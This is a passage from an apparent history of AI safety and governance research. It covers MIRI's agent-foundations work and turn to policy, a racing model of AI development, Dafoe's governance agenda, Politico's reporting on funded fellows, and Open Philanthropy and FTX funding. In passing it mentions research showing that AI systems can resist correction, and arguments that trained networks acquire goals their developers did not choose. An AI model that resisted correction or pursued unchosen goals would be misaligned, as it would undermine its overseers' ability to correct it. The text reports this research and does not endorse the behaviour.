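In 2017 MIRI shifted most of its effort to new research, which it kept largely private. Its researchers looked for a way to build powerful AI whose thinking people could understand, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. In December 2020 Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong.

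Soares was writing about the newer project, though people sometimes take this as the end of agent foundations. MIRI's theorists were still publishing. Garrabrant had a new framework for describing agents, called Cartesian frames, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners whose possible models of the world may not include the true one. Ryan Carey had shown that Russell's helpful robots can resist correction when the true model is missing.

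After the failure, Soares and Yudkowsky were no more hopeful about other people's methods. MIRI said its next steps would probably not resemble the approaches popular elsewhere. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities. It announced the change in January 2024 and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Much of the book's argument concerns inner alignment. It says that developers grow a network by training it and cannot choose the goals it ends up with. The conclusion therefore depends on claims about deep learning, and a reader could accept it while rejecting every theorem MIRI proved.

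Christiano said in 2016 that if prosaic alignment was impossible, people would have to rely on coordination. MIRI has acted on that advice, but it has not produced the strong evidence of impossibility he thought it would take to persuade AI researchers. The experiments on inner alignment do give MIRI's worry more support than it had in 2016.

### Theory in 2026

Other organisations now employ many of the theorists. In June 2026 *Sequent*, by Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, announced a large nonprofit for alignment research, since renamed Resolution. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, which studies neural networks using singular learning theory, a theory of statistical learning that uses algebraic geometry. They planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists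 a basic grant of $108m and another $52m that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is more than twenty times what MIRI expected to spend in 2020.

Irving, who helped invent debate, leads Resolution, which lists debate, learning theory and agent foundations among the areas it hopes to combine. Its founders want to prove, for example, that with enough training and data a debate method leaves only an acceptably small chance of unsafe behaviour. They would prove this for systems that satisfy certain assumptions about how they learn, then use experiments to bring actual training closer to those assumptions. They do not expect to prove it for real neural networks.

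This is closer to Shannon's chess tree than to ordinary testing, but Resolution is less cautious than MIRI was about delegating research to AI. Soares and Fallenstein focused on problems they thought people could not safely hand over to machines, while Resolution is counting on AI systems to do much of its mathematics and experiments. Its founders admit that this may not work in time, and that mistakes of judgement in such research are hard to catch.

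Resolution also names Christiano's Alignment Research Center and Simplex as growing theory groups. Demski is still working on agents that trust their successors. Ngo once explained his doubts about agent foundations by comparing intelligence to fitness. He reports in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that Resolution offered him a post in agent foundations, then withdrew the offer because his public political opinions might make it harder to hire others.

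### One lineage, two research programmes

Agent foundations and much of deep-learning alignment are one tradition if a tradition is a line of research descended from common texts, teachers and institutions. Christiano learned about the alignment problem partly at MIRI's workshops, Hubinger brought his work on inner alignment from MIRI to Anthropic, and researchers on both sides argued in the same places. Some deep-learning alignment work falls outside this lineage. Stuart Russell came to the problem from mainstream AI, and many engineers who now train models to follow instructions have never read a MIRI paper.

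Agent-foundations theory and deep-learning alignment are two traditions if a tradition is a shared way of doing research, with agreed methods and standards for a good result. An engineer would not accept a proof that a logical inductor exists as evidence that her model is honest, and Yudkowsky would not accept a good score on an honesty test either. Resolution's plan would combine the two approaches if its theorems turn out to apply to the networks that companies train.

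The difference matters when criticising or defending the camp as a whole. The failure of MIRI's 2017 project is not evidence against experiments on language models, which share none of its methods. The commercial success of those models also does not show that MIRI's worry is unfounded, since a network with the wrong goal could also do well in training.

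## The longtermist origins of AI governance research

A reliable way to align a superintelligence would be useless if the first company able to build one skipped it to save time. At the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, this worry grew into a second field of research alongside alignment. Nick Bostrom, who had argued in *Astronomical Waste* that humanity's survival matters more than the speed of technological progress, studied with two co-authors what would make developers hurry.

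### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competition to build the first powerful AI as a game. According to MIRI, Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow there, so the model came from the camp's two oldest institutions.

Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is small, skill matters little, so a team can overtake its rivals by dropping a few precautions.

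Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. The team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two fully hostile teams compete, µ is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose the same safety level *s*, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so this adds 0.01*s* to its expected value. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by one percentage point, which subtracts 0.005. Lowering safety therefore benefits the team whenever *s* is above 0.5. Both teams keep lowering it until they reach a Nash equilibrium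 at 0.5, where neither can gain by changing its choice alone and the first AI causes a disaster half the time.

Each team now expects a payoff of 0.25, instead of the 0.5 it would have expected if both had kept to complete safety.

With *n* teams, equilibrium safety in this version of the game is µ/(*en*), capped at 1. Five hostile teams would choose a safety level of 0.2. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would take every precaution.

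The counter-intuitive result concerns information. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams when µ is 1.

| What each team knows | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak tries to make up for it by taking risks, so at full enmity a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, and it takes large risks if a rival is close behind. In the paper's abstract, Armstrong and colleagues make the stronger claim that danger keeps rising as teams know more. That claim fails in the right-hand column, where public knowledge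 is safer than private knowledge, and they acknowledge this exception in the body of the paper.

This result needs strong assumptions. The first AI must decide the whole outcome, so that a losing team gains nothing except through its goodwill towards the winner. Dropping precautions must always make a team faster. The teams must know the odds of disaster and choose their safety levels without being able to inspect one another or make binding agreements. "Information" here also covers only capability. The model leaves out discoveries that a design is dangerous or that a rival is being careful, either of which might make a team slow down. So the result is not a reason to object to companies publishing their safety practices.

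In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance was a fairly realistic assumption, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that publish test scores with every new model are now much closer to the bottom row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between countries, merging projects and favouring technical approaches in which teams gain little from carelessness. They also acknowledged that teams which hide their capabilities may find it harder to trust one another. Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later warned that describing AI development as a race could itself do harm.

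### Dafoe's research agenda

FHI had modeled one problem but had not listed the others. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale, wrote that list after joining in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) wrote that AI safety deals with how people build AI, while the new field of AI governance deals with the institutions and circumstances in which they build and use it.

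Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects to reach superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months if it makes a big push. The abilities might be in cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research, and nobody knows which will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. The laboratory, its government and rival governments all need advice, and Dafoe wanted researchers to have worked it out beforehand.

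The agenda has three parts, which Dafoe explained by comparing the task to building a new city. The first, the technical landscape, is like the price and strength of steel. It covers what AI systems might be able to do, how quickly they will progress given the available computing power, talent and data, and whether outsiders could tell a safe system from an unsafe one. The second, AI politics, is like the quarrels between developers and residents. It covers how AI might change inequality, surveillance and the balance of military power, and what would start or end an international race. The third, ideal governance, is like the master plan. It covers what institutions people would build if they could cooperate, and what values those institutions should serve.

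Dafoe named four kinds of catastrophe. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow. A country that feared a rival's sudden advantage could start a great-power war. Developers could build superhuman systems that do not share human values. Dafoe cited *Racing to the Precipice* to support the claim that a race makes this more likely. Finally, competition could force everyone to gradually give up what they care about to avoid falling behind.

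Only one of these four requires a misaligned machine, so historians, economists and specialists in international relations could also contribute to the agenda. Its priorities were still longtermist. Dafoe wrote that he focused on extreme risks because his readers did, including many in effective altruism, and that this did not necessarily mean such risks were likely or the most important. He told researchers to prefer questions that were important, tractable and neglected, the test that effective altruists use to choose causes. In the acknowledgements he thanked Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. He also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Singularity Institute and later managed Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, and Remco Zwetsloot, who later co-founded a fellowship programme in Washington.

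Dafoe also presented the outline to policy audiences. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), he said solutions were needed by an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". Slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) add a fourth part, policy, which Dafoe described as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term action, a description that fits much of the field's later work.

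### The report on malicious use

In 2017 FHI held a workshop on the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, a subject that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had set aside. The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which Sandberg calls influential. Its 26 authors included Miles Brundage of FHI, Shahar Avin of the Cambridge existential-risk centre, and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. Their co-authors included Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group; Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank; and Joanna Bryson, who is better known for work on AI ethics.

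The report divided threats into digital, physical and political ones, and kept to attacks that seemed possible within about five years. For example, fraudsters once had to choose between sending the same crude email to thousands of people and writing a convincing one to a single victim, but a program that can write personal messages would let them send convincing emails to thousands. The report recommended borrowing practices from computer security, such as hiring people to attack a system before criminals do, and asking whether some research was too dangerous to publish in full.

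Contributors to this report did not have to believe in superintelligence, so it is poor evidence that they shared a philosophy. The report gave the Oxford group allies in security and civil liberties, and a subject that officials already understood.

### From Oxford to Washington

In 2021 FHI's governance programme, now called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), became an independent organisation to escape the restrictions of Oxford's philosophy faculty. By then its research was quite varied. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding published a study of China's AI capabilities that, according to Sandberg, corrected several common misconceptions about competition with the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any enormous profits widely. Others studied the failed 1946 attempt to put nuclear weapons under international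 control.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), an investigation for Politico, reports that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55m before its launch and another $42m in 2021. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, later oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House and then ran RAND, a much older think tank with close ties to the American military. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5m in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10m in May for work on biosecurity, with both grants to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

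CSET says it chooses its own projects and recommendations, and some of its researchers have stressed harms from existing systems. RAND says its rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings. Such rules can protect individual studies, but funders also affect a field by deciding which subjects have full-time researchers.

Legal scholars founded the Institute for Law and AI as the Legal Priorities Project, with an openly longtermist research programme, and later gave it a name that mentions only its subject. The institute's literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, still begins much as Dafoe's agenda did, with the technical forms advanced AI could take, how it could be reached and when it is likely to arrive.

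### Chips, licences and standards

Dafoe's 2018 agenda treated computing power as one of the inputs to AI progress that researchers should measure. It listed standards and verification among the ways to avoid or end an AI race. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, officials wanted proposals they could put into law. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for policy work and that the few existing experts had more requests than they could handle.

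Computing power attracted researchers because governments can track and control it more easily than algorithms, which are hard to find or count and which anyone can copy. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which a government can count, tax or refuse to export. Licensing would require companies to get permission before they train or release the most capable models, and standards would specify the tests and precautions needed to get it. GovAI researchers worked on all three subjects, often with co-authors from AI companies and universities.

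Each of these proposals changes a number in the race model. A standard sets a minimum for *s*. Licences and export controls reduce *n*, the number of teams. Export controls could still fail, because safety in the model depends on the product of enmity and the number of teams. Going from three teams to two makes the race safer only if enmity rises by less than half, and cutting a rival country off from chips may well raise it by more.

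Longtermist language became less common as the work became more practical. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe wrote that people neglected the transition to advanced AI partly because its effects would spread across the world and over generations. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2022), a chapter for an Oxford handbook, uses a broader definition that covers the norms and institutions shaping how people build and deploy AI, and efforts "to make it go well".

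Some critics suspect that researchers hid their motives once effective altruism had become an embarrassment. They had a reason to be careful after Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, was disgraced in late 2022. But they also had less need of longtermism because, as Sam Bowman had pointed out, the case for preventing an AI catastrophe does not depend on it. The change in wording fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it which is right.

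### Politico's investigation of the fellows

Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation on 13 October 2023, while Congress was working out how to regulate AI. It focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit co-founded by Zwetsloot that trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work in government and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes placements of one or two years, mostly for specialists in AI and biotechnology. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

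Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, having set aside nearly $3m for the first group in 2022. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of defence, homeland security and state. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a Senate meeting with technology executives that was closed to the press.

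Politico also described financial and personal ties between Open Philanthropy and the companies that Congress might regulate. The foundation gave OpenAI $30m in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, had invested in Anthropic. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

The investigation went well beyond this, suggesting that the network was pushing Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules on bias, privacy and copyright, and that the resulting laws could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. The computer scientist Deborah Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system. Tim Stretton, an ethics campaigner, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

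Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He said it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Politico asked what share of its funding still came from the foundation. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had not played an active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that many of the people it funded on AI policy did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

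An Open Philanthropy page from August 2022 counts against part of the reply about screening. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. That wording had disappeared from Horizon's page by the time Politico looked.

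The evidence that fellows changed legislation is weaker. Politico found an Open Philanthropy page saying that fellows would help draft bills, but did not identify any clause a fellow had written. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on a law about computer chips. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing.

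Politico's best example of direct lobbying came from outside the fellowship. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a rival philanthropic network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked them to keep it off the internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal was not yet final.

In the debate over whether licensing would help the biggest companies, Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic while leaving smaller firms alone. That is true for firms that stay small, but a firm trying to catch up would face the same costs with less money. The market concentration Raji objects to would also be a benefit in the race model, where having fewer competitors usually reduces the pressure to cut corners. She and supporters of licensing disagree partly about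 whether that pressure is more dangerous than a market controlled by two or three companies.

Four days later, Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence" in Washington. Politico had quoted a former congressman who suspected an attempt to mask the programme's connections, but much of Politico's information about the placements came from Horizon's public website. The available evidence shows that Open Philanthropy's role was easy to overlook, which is a good reason for congressional offices to state who pays their fellows.

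### Background and recommendations in 2026

In 2026, governance researchers with a longtermist background still mostly study the most capable models, catastrophic misuse, and competition between companies or countries. They seldom study biased hiring software. Their background is much less useful for predicting what they recommend than for predicting which problems they work on.

In 2023, people with very similar connections disagreed about licensing. Matheny and Scharre supported it, while Jack Clark, who had worked on the malicious-use report and co-founded Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Campos and Schiff describe a deeper split over whether to slow AI down. Some people in the field want to work with the leading companies and use their models to speed up safety research. Others, including MIRI, want governments to stop development until someone finds a technical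 solution, though both sides learned about the problem from many of the same people.

Many people outside the lineage support its recommendations. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* points out that national security hawks and effective altruists both tend to favour export controls on chips for China. A hawk may want America to win the race, whereas Armstrong and colleagues wanted the racers to slow down, so they could disagree about a treaty that limited both countries. The company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 also wanted governments to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

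Most of these public positions on licensing date from 2023, and people may have changed their minds since. A better test would compare advice on a single bill from researchers with and without longtermist training or funding. Even if the difference were clear, the training or funding might not be the cause, because a foundation that worries about catastrophe will tend to choose researchers who already share the worry.

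## Shared funding, forums and training since 2012

Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the early work on AI governance, grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator with little interest in AI. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities backed by good evidence, such as those that hand out malaria nets. Effective altruism (EA) first became known for this kind of giving. In 2016 Karnofsky, by then running Open Philanthropy, made AI risk one of its main causes. Its grants went to mathematicians at MIRI, Stuart Russell's students at Berkeley, researchers at OpenAI and policy analysts in Washington.

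### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Some of the people who built effective altruism were worried about AI before the movement had a name. Karnofsky calls them "pre-effective-altruists" in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He began meeting them in 2007 and associated them mainly with *Overcoming Bias* and later *LessWrong*. People such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman pointed him to Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. People rarely wrote about charity on *LessWrong* until 2010, when the site held a contest for the best article on efficient giving. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, became a full-time organisation in 2012, and so did 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The name "effective altruism" caught on the next year.

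AI risk therefore had supporters inside EA from the start. They still had to persuade people like Karnofsky, who preferred projects where people could learn from the results. His 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute relied partly on the assumption that some people in computer science must understand the question and were silent because they had strong objections.

Karnofsky gave up that assumption between 2013 and 2015. After moving to San Francisco, he met more people who worked on machine learning and found that their colleagues had no specific rebuttal, but were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious. He expected researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence*. Instead, Russell agreed there was a problem, the published criticisms seemed weak, and no AI researcher he saw used Karnofsky's argument about tools and agents. He also learned more about reinforcement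 learning, which made agents look easier to build than tools. The Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 convinced him there were no strong hidden objections. He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise.

This reasoning removes an objection to worrying about AI, but it does not show that the danger is real, because the silence of experts who have not thought about a question is not evidence either way. Karnofsky's social life had also changed. He now shared a house with Nick Beckstead, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, and he thought his new circle had influenced him a little.

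Karnofsky's change of mind mattered so much because Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few individuals great weight in its decisions. In 2016 he made the case for the new priority in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI" would be developed within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as farming or industry had. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but thought the stakes justified a bet. Most organisations working on the risks already had links to EA, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning. Karnofsky wanted leading researchers from that field to join them, so he aimed to bring the lineages together from the beginning.

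### The early grants

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for many grants, and political opponents later used these records against the field. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* (2017), the foundation recalled that it first funded MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research. *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) describes an Open Philanthropy grant to Bostrom's institute, and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) describes a smaller one to a charity that helps university researchers.

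| Recipient | Year | Amount | Purpose or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 | Some value in its work, but doubts about its approach |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5.6m over five years | Start a centre that needed substantial new money |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30m over three years | A partnership and a seat on the board |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2017 | $2.0m | General support |
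| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 2017 | $403,890 | Its own costs and its work with the Berkeley centre |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75m over three years | Renewal and increase |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 | $55m | Launch a think tank on security and new technology |

According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the grant to OpenAI began with OpenAI asking about funding for safety research. The foundation responded by proposing a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee safety and governance with another director, and visit about once a week. It expected most of the grant's benefit to come from this role. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. The two sides already knew each other well. Dario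 Amodei and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

Critics inside the field think the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI progress. Campos and Schiff report the usual defence, that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant may have bought a say in its approach to safety. These two claims are in some tension, because a company does not usually give much influence in return for money it can easily replace. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, joined it that year. She left after she and three other directors failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

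Jaan Tallinn, the other large early donor, has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for donors and applicants, the fund made 89 grants worth $35m in 2025. Tallinn's priorities include legal limits on AI, such as certificates for data centres and compulsory off-switches. Outside recommenders assess the applications. One of them, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he worked more hours than the fund required but still could not investigate every promising applicant. He had to rely heavily on rules of thumb, which probably helps applicants the recommenders already know.

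### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund, which aimed to give away at least $100m that year and perhaps as much as $1bn. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to lead it. By September the fund had committed about $160m to AI safety, biosecurity and other projects meant to improve the long-term future.

FTX collapsed in November, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and the company could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned together on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some organisations lost money they had planned to spend, and FTX's administrators wanted the return of money FTX had already paid out. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed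 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27m.

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply for help. But it paused most new longtermist grants while it worked out how much stricter its grantmaking would have to be. Most of the field's main organisations survived, partly because their largest donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had a separate fortune. The field has never had to operate without his funding.

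### What the totals count

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has since greatly increased its spending on AI. Its totals are easy to misread because they cover different things. The AI figures in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* cover technical safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people). The post gives a separate total for biosecurity and does not mention governance grants in either total. The *AI safety funder bulletin* instead adds up published grants.

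| Total | Period | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $330m | All years to 2023 | Grants for AI risk | Campos and Schiff |
| $168m | 2024 | Technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| $351m | 2025 | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| About $400m | 2025 | Public grants from its AI fund and a fund for global catastrophic risks | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Over $1bn | 2025 | Every cause, including global health | Coefficient Giving |
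| Over $1bn | 2026, expected | Technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |

The 2026 figure is a total of promised grants, some of which cover several years. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70m over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68m over three. Coefficient Giving committed $352m in August 2026, about as much as it did in all of 2025. It is hurrying because its staff think transformative AI may be only a few years away and want organisations to be ready if many new donors appear.

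The bulletin's estimates for 11 funders add up to about $550m in 2025, with nearly three-quarters from Coefficient Giving. For 2026 the total is about $1.8bn, with a little over half from Coefficient Giving. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. FAR AI's backers show how closely the funders overlap. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Tallinn's fund, Schmidt Sciences and CSET, which began with Open Philanthropy's money.

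The field now depends less on one donor but more on the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing for AI safety in 2025, and the bulletin expects it to give $250m in 2026. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, held about $500m of Anthropic shares in late 2025, in a nonprofit vehicle. When Anthropic's shares began trading in 2026, its seven co-founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their stakes was worth $112bn, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They have not promised it to AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the money is likely to follow EA's priorities. Early in 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one EA conference, more than twice as many as from four rival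 AI developers combined, as Transformer reported in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if the leading companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person he consulted suggested that money might then matter less. This could be true if the fall meant that dangerous AI was further away, but a price war could also ruin investors while the technology kept improving. Unlike FTX's failure, such a crash would hurt several large donors at once.

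### From a first article to a first job

Until recently, few universities taught AI risk. As Campos and Schiff explain, funders often had to support people without the degrees or track records that established fields use to judge applicants. The field built its own substitutes for these credentials.

A student may start with 80,000 Hours, which offers articles, a podcast, personal advice and a job board. It is named after the number of working hours in a typical career. It once covered a wide range of causes but has concentrated on AI since 2025. The student may then take a reading course, in which small groups discuss a set syllabus with a facilitator. BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, runs the best-known course, which grew out of a curriculum by Richard Ngo. BlueDot says it has trained several thousand people.

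The most selective step is a mentored research programme. MATS, originally the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, began in 2021 with a handful of people working under Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI. By 2025 it was taking around 100 at a time. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that the programme's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, which is about 4 per cent. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78 per cent of those who replied said they were working on alignment, including those doing independent research.

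All these figures come from the programmes. People who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey, so 78 per cent is probably too high for alumni as a whole. That figure also does not measure how much MATS helped, because anyone who can get into such a competitive programme might have found a safety job anyway. Comparing the people MATS accepted with those it narrowly rejected would give a better idea of its effect.

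The team behind *LessWrong* launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a more selective site for technical work. It replaced a smaller forum that MIRI had run for agent foundations. Anyone can read it, and its posts also appear on *LessWrong*. To become a member, a researcher must win "significant trust" from existing members, usually by writing good posts on *LessWrong* first. Professional work on alignment is not enough, so a professor who has never posted has to build a reputation there in the same way as a student without a degree.

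The Forum let MIRI's theorists argue with researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind within hours, instead of the months a conference would have taken. But it also made it easier for them to ignore everyone else. In 2023 David Krueger, who has worked on both sides, listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. Some academics read the more speculative posts on *LessWrong* and concluded that its members were overconfident amateurs.

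With a MATS project and a few well-received posts, the student can apply for a job or for a small grant to work alone. The Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund, gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. Coefficient Giving advises newcomers to use BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, then to look for work on the 80,000 Hours job board, where Coefficient Giving's grantees advertise. It has also funded BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and MATS, so someone can go from a first article to a salary entirely within organisations it supports.

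### Selection and persuasion

People in these organisations agree on many things, and many have the same funder. The funder may have changed their minds, or it may have chosen people who already agreed with it. Such choices can make a field more uniform even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly divided over whether human-level AI is near. If a funder supports 40 who think it is and 10 who do not, and the rest leave the field, four-fifths of the remaining researchers will think it is near.

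There is good evidence that funders selected people who already shared their views. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that one of the best things philanthropists can do is support people and communities that deeply share their values. His foundation, Open Philanthropy, described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". Russell and Bostrom had published their views before Open Philanthropy funded them, and their views had already helped persuade Karnofsky.

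MIRI does not fit either explanation well. It accepted more than $4m from a foundation that doubted its methods, and it later became more pessimistic about the research that foundation preferred.

Money may have had more effect on what people study. A researcher can change topic to win a grant without changing her opinion of the danger. Chris Olah led interpretability research at Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety attributes the popularity of one branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, to the company's leaders and sympathetic grant-makers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, both interpretability researchers, joked that students need advisers, funders need people to give money to, and "There is free pizza." Leicht, in *The Flood*, warns of a similar effect in Washington, where only a few AI safety groups are ready to absorb large donations. He argues that most of these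 groups think alike about tactics and have reason to defend their position.

Open Philanthropy spread ideas as well as money. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes an in-house team that investigated whether powerful AI would come soon, advance fast, have large effects and be dangerous. The team's published reports could persuade people who never received a grant. Many AI safety researchers also live in the same few cities, where friends and housemates influence one another.

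Researchers could test whether grants change people's views by surveying applicants before a funding decision and again several years later, then comparing those who narrowly succeeded with those who narrowly failed. If the funder only selects for existing views, both groups should start with similar views and change in similar ways. If grants persuade people, the successful applicants' views should move closer to the funder's. The survey would have to include applicants who left the field, because otherwise their departure could look like persuasion.

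The collapse of the Future Fund is a rougher test of whether funding affects opinions, since it cut off some projects for reasons unrelated to their quality. If funding does affect opinions, people who lost their grants should have moved away from their former funder's views more than similar people whose grants continued. However, many of those who lost grants turned to Open Philanthropy, which held much the same views.

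MATS could run the cleanest experiment by admitting borderline applicants at random and later surveying everyone in that group, admitted or not. This would be harder for Coefficient Giving because it finds most of its AI grantees through its own research and has no list of the people it never considered.

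## Independent evaluators and government institutes since 2022

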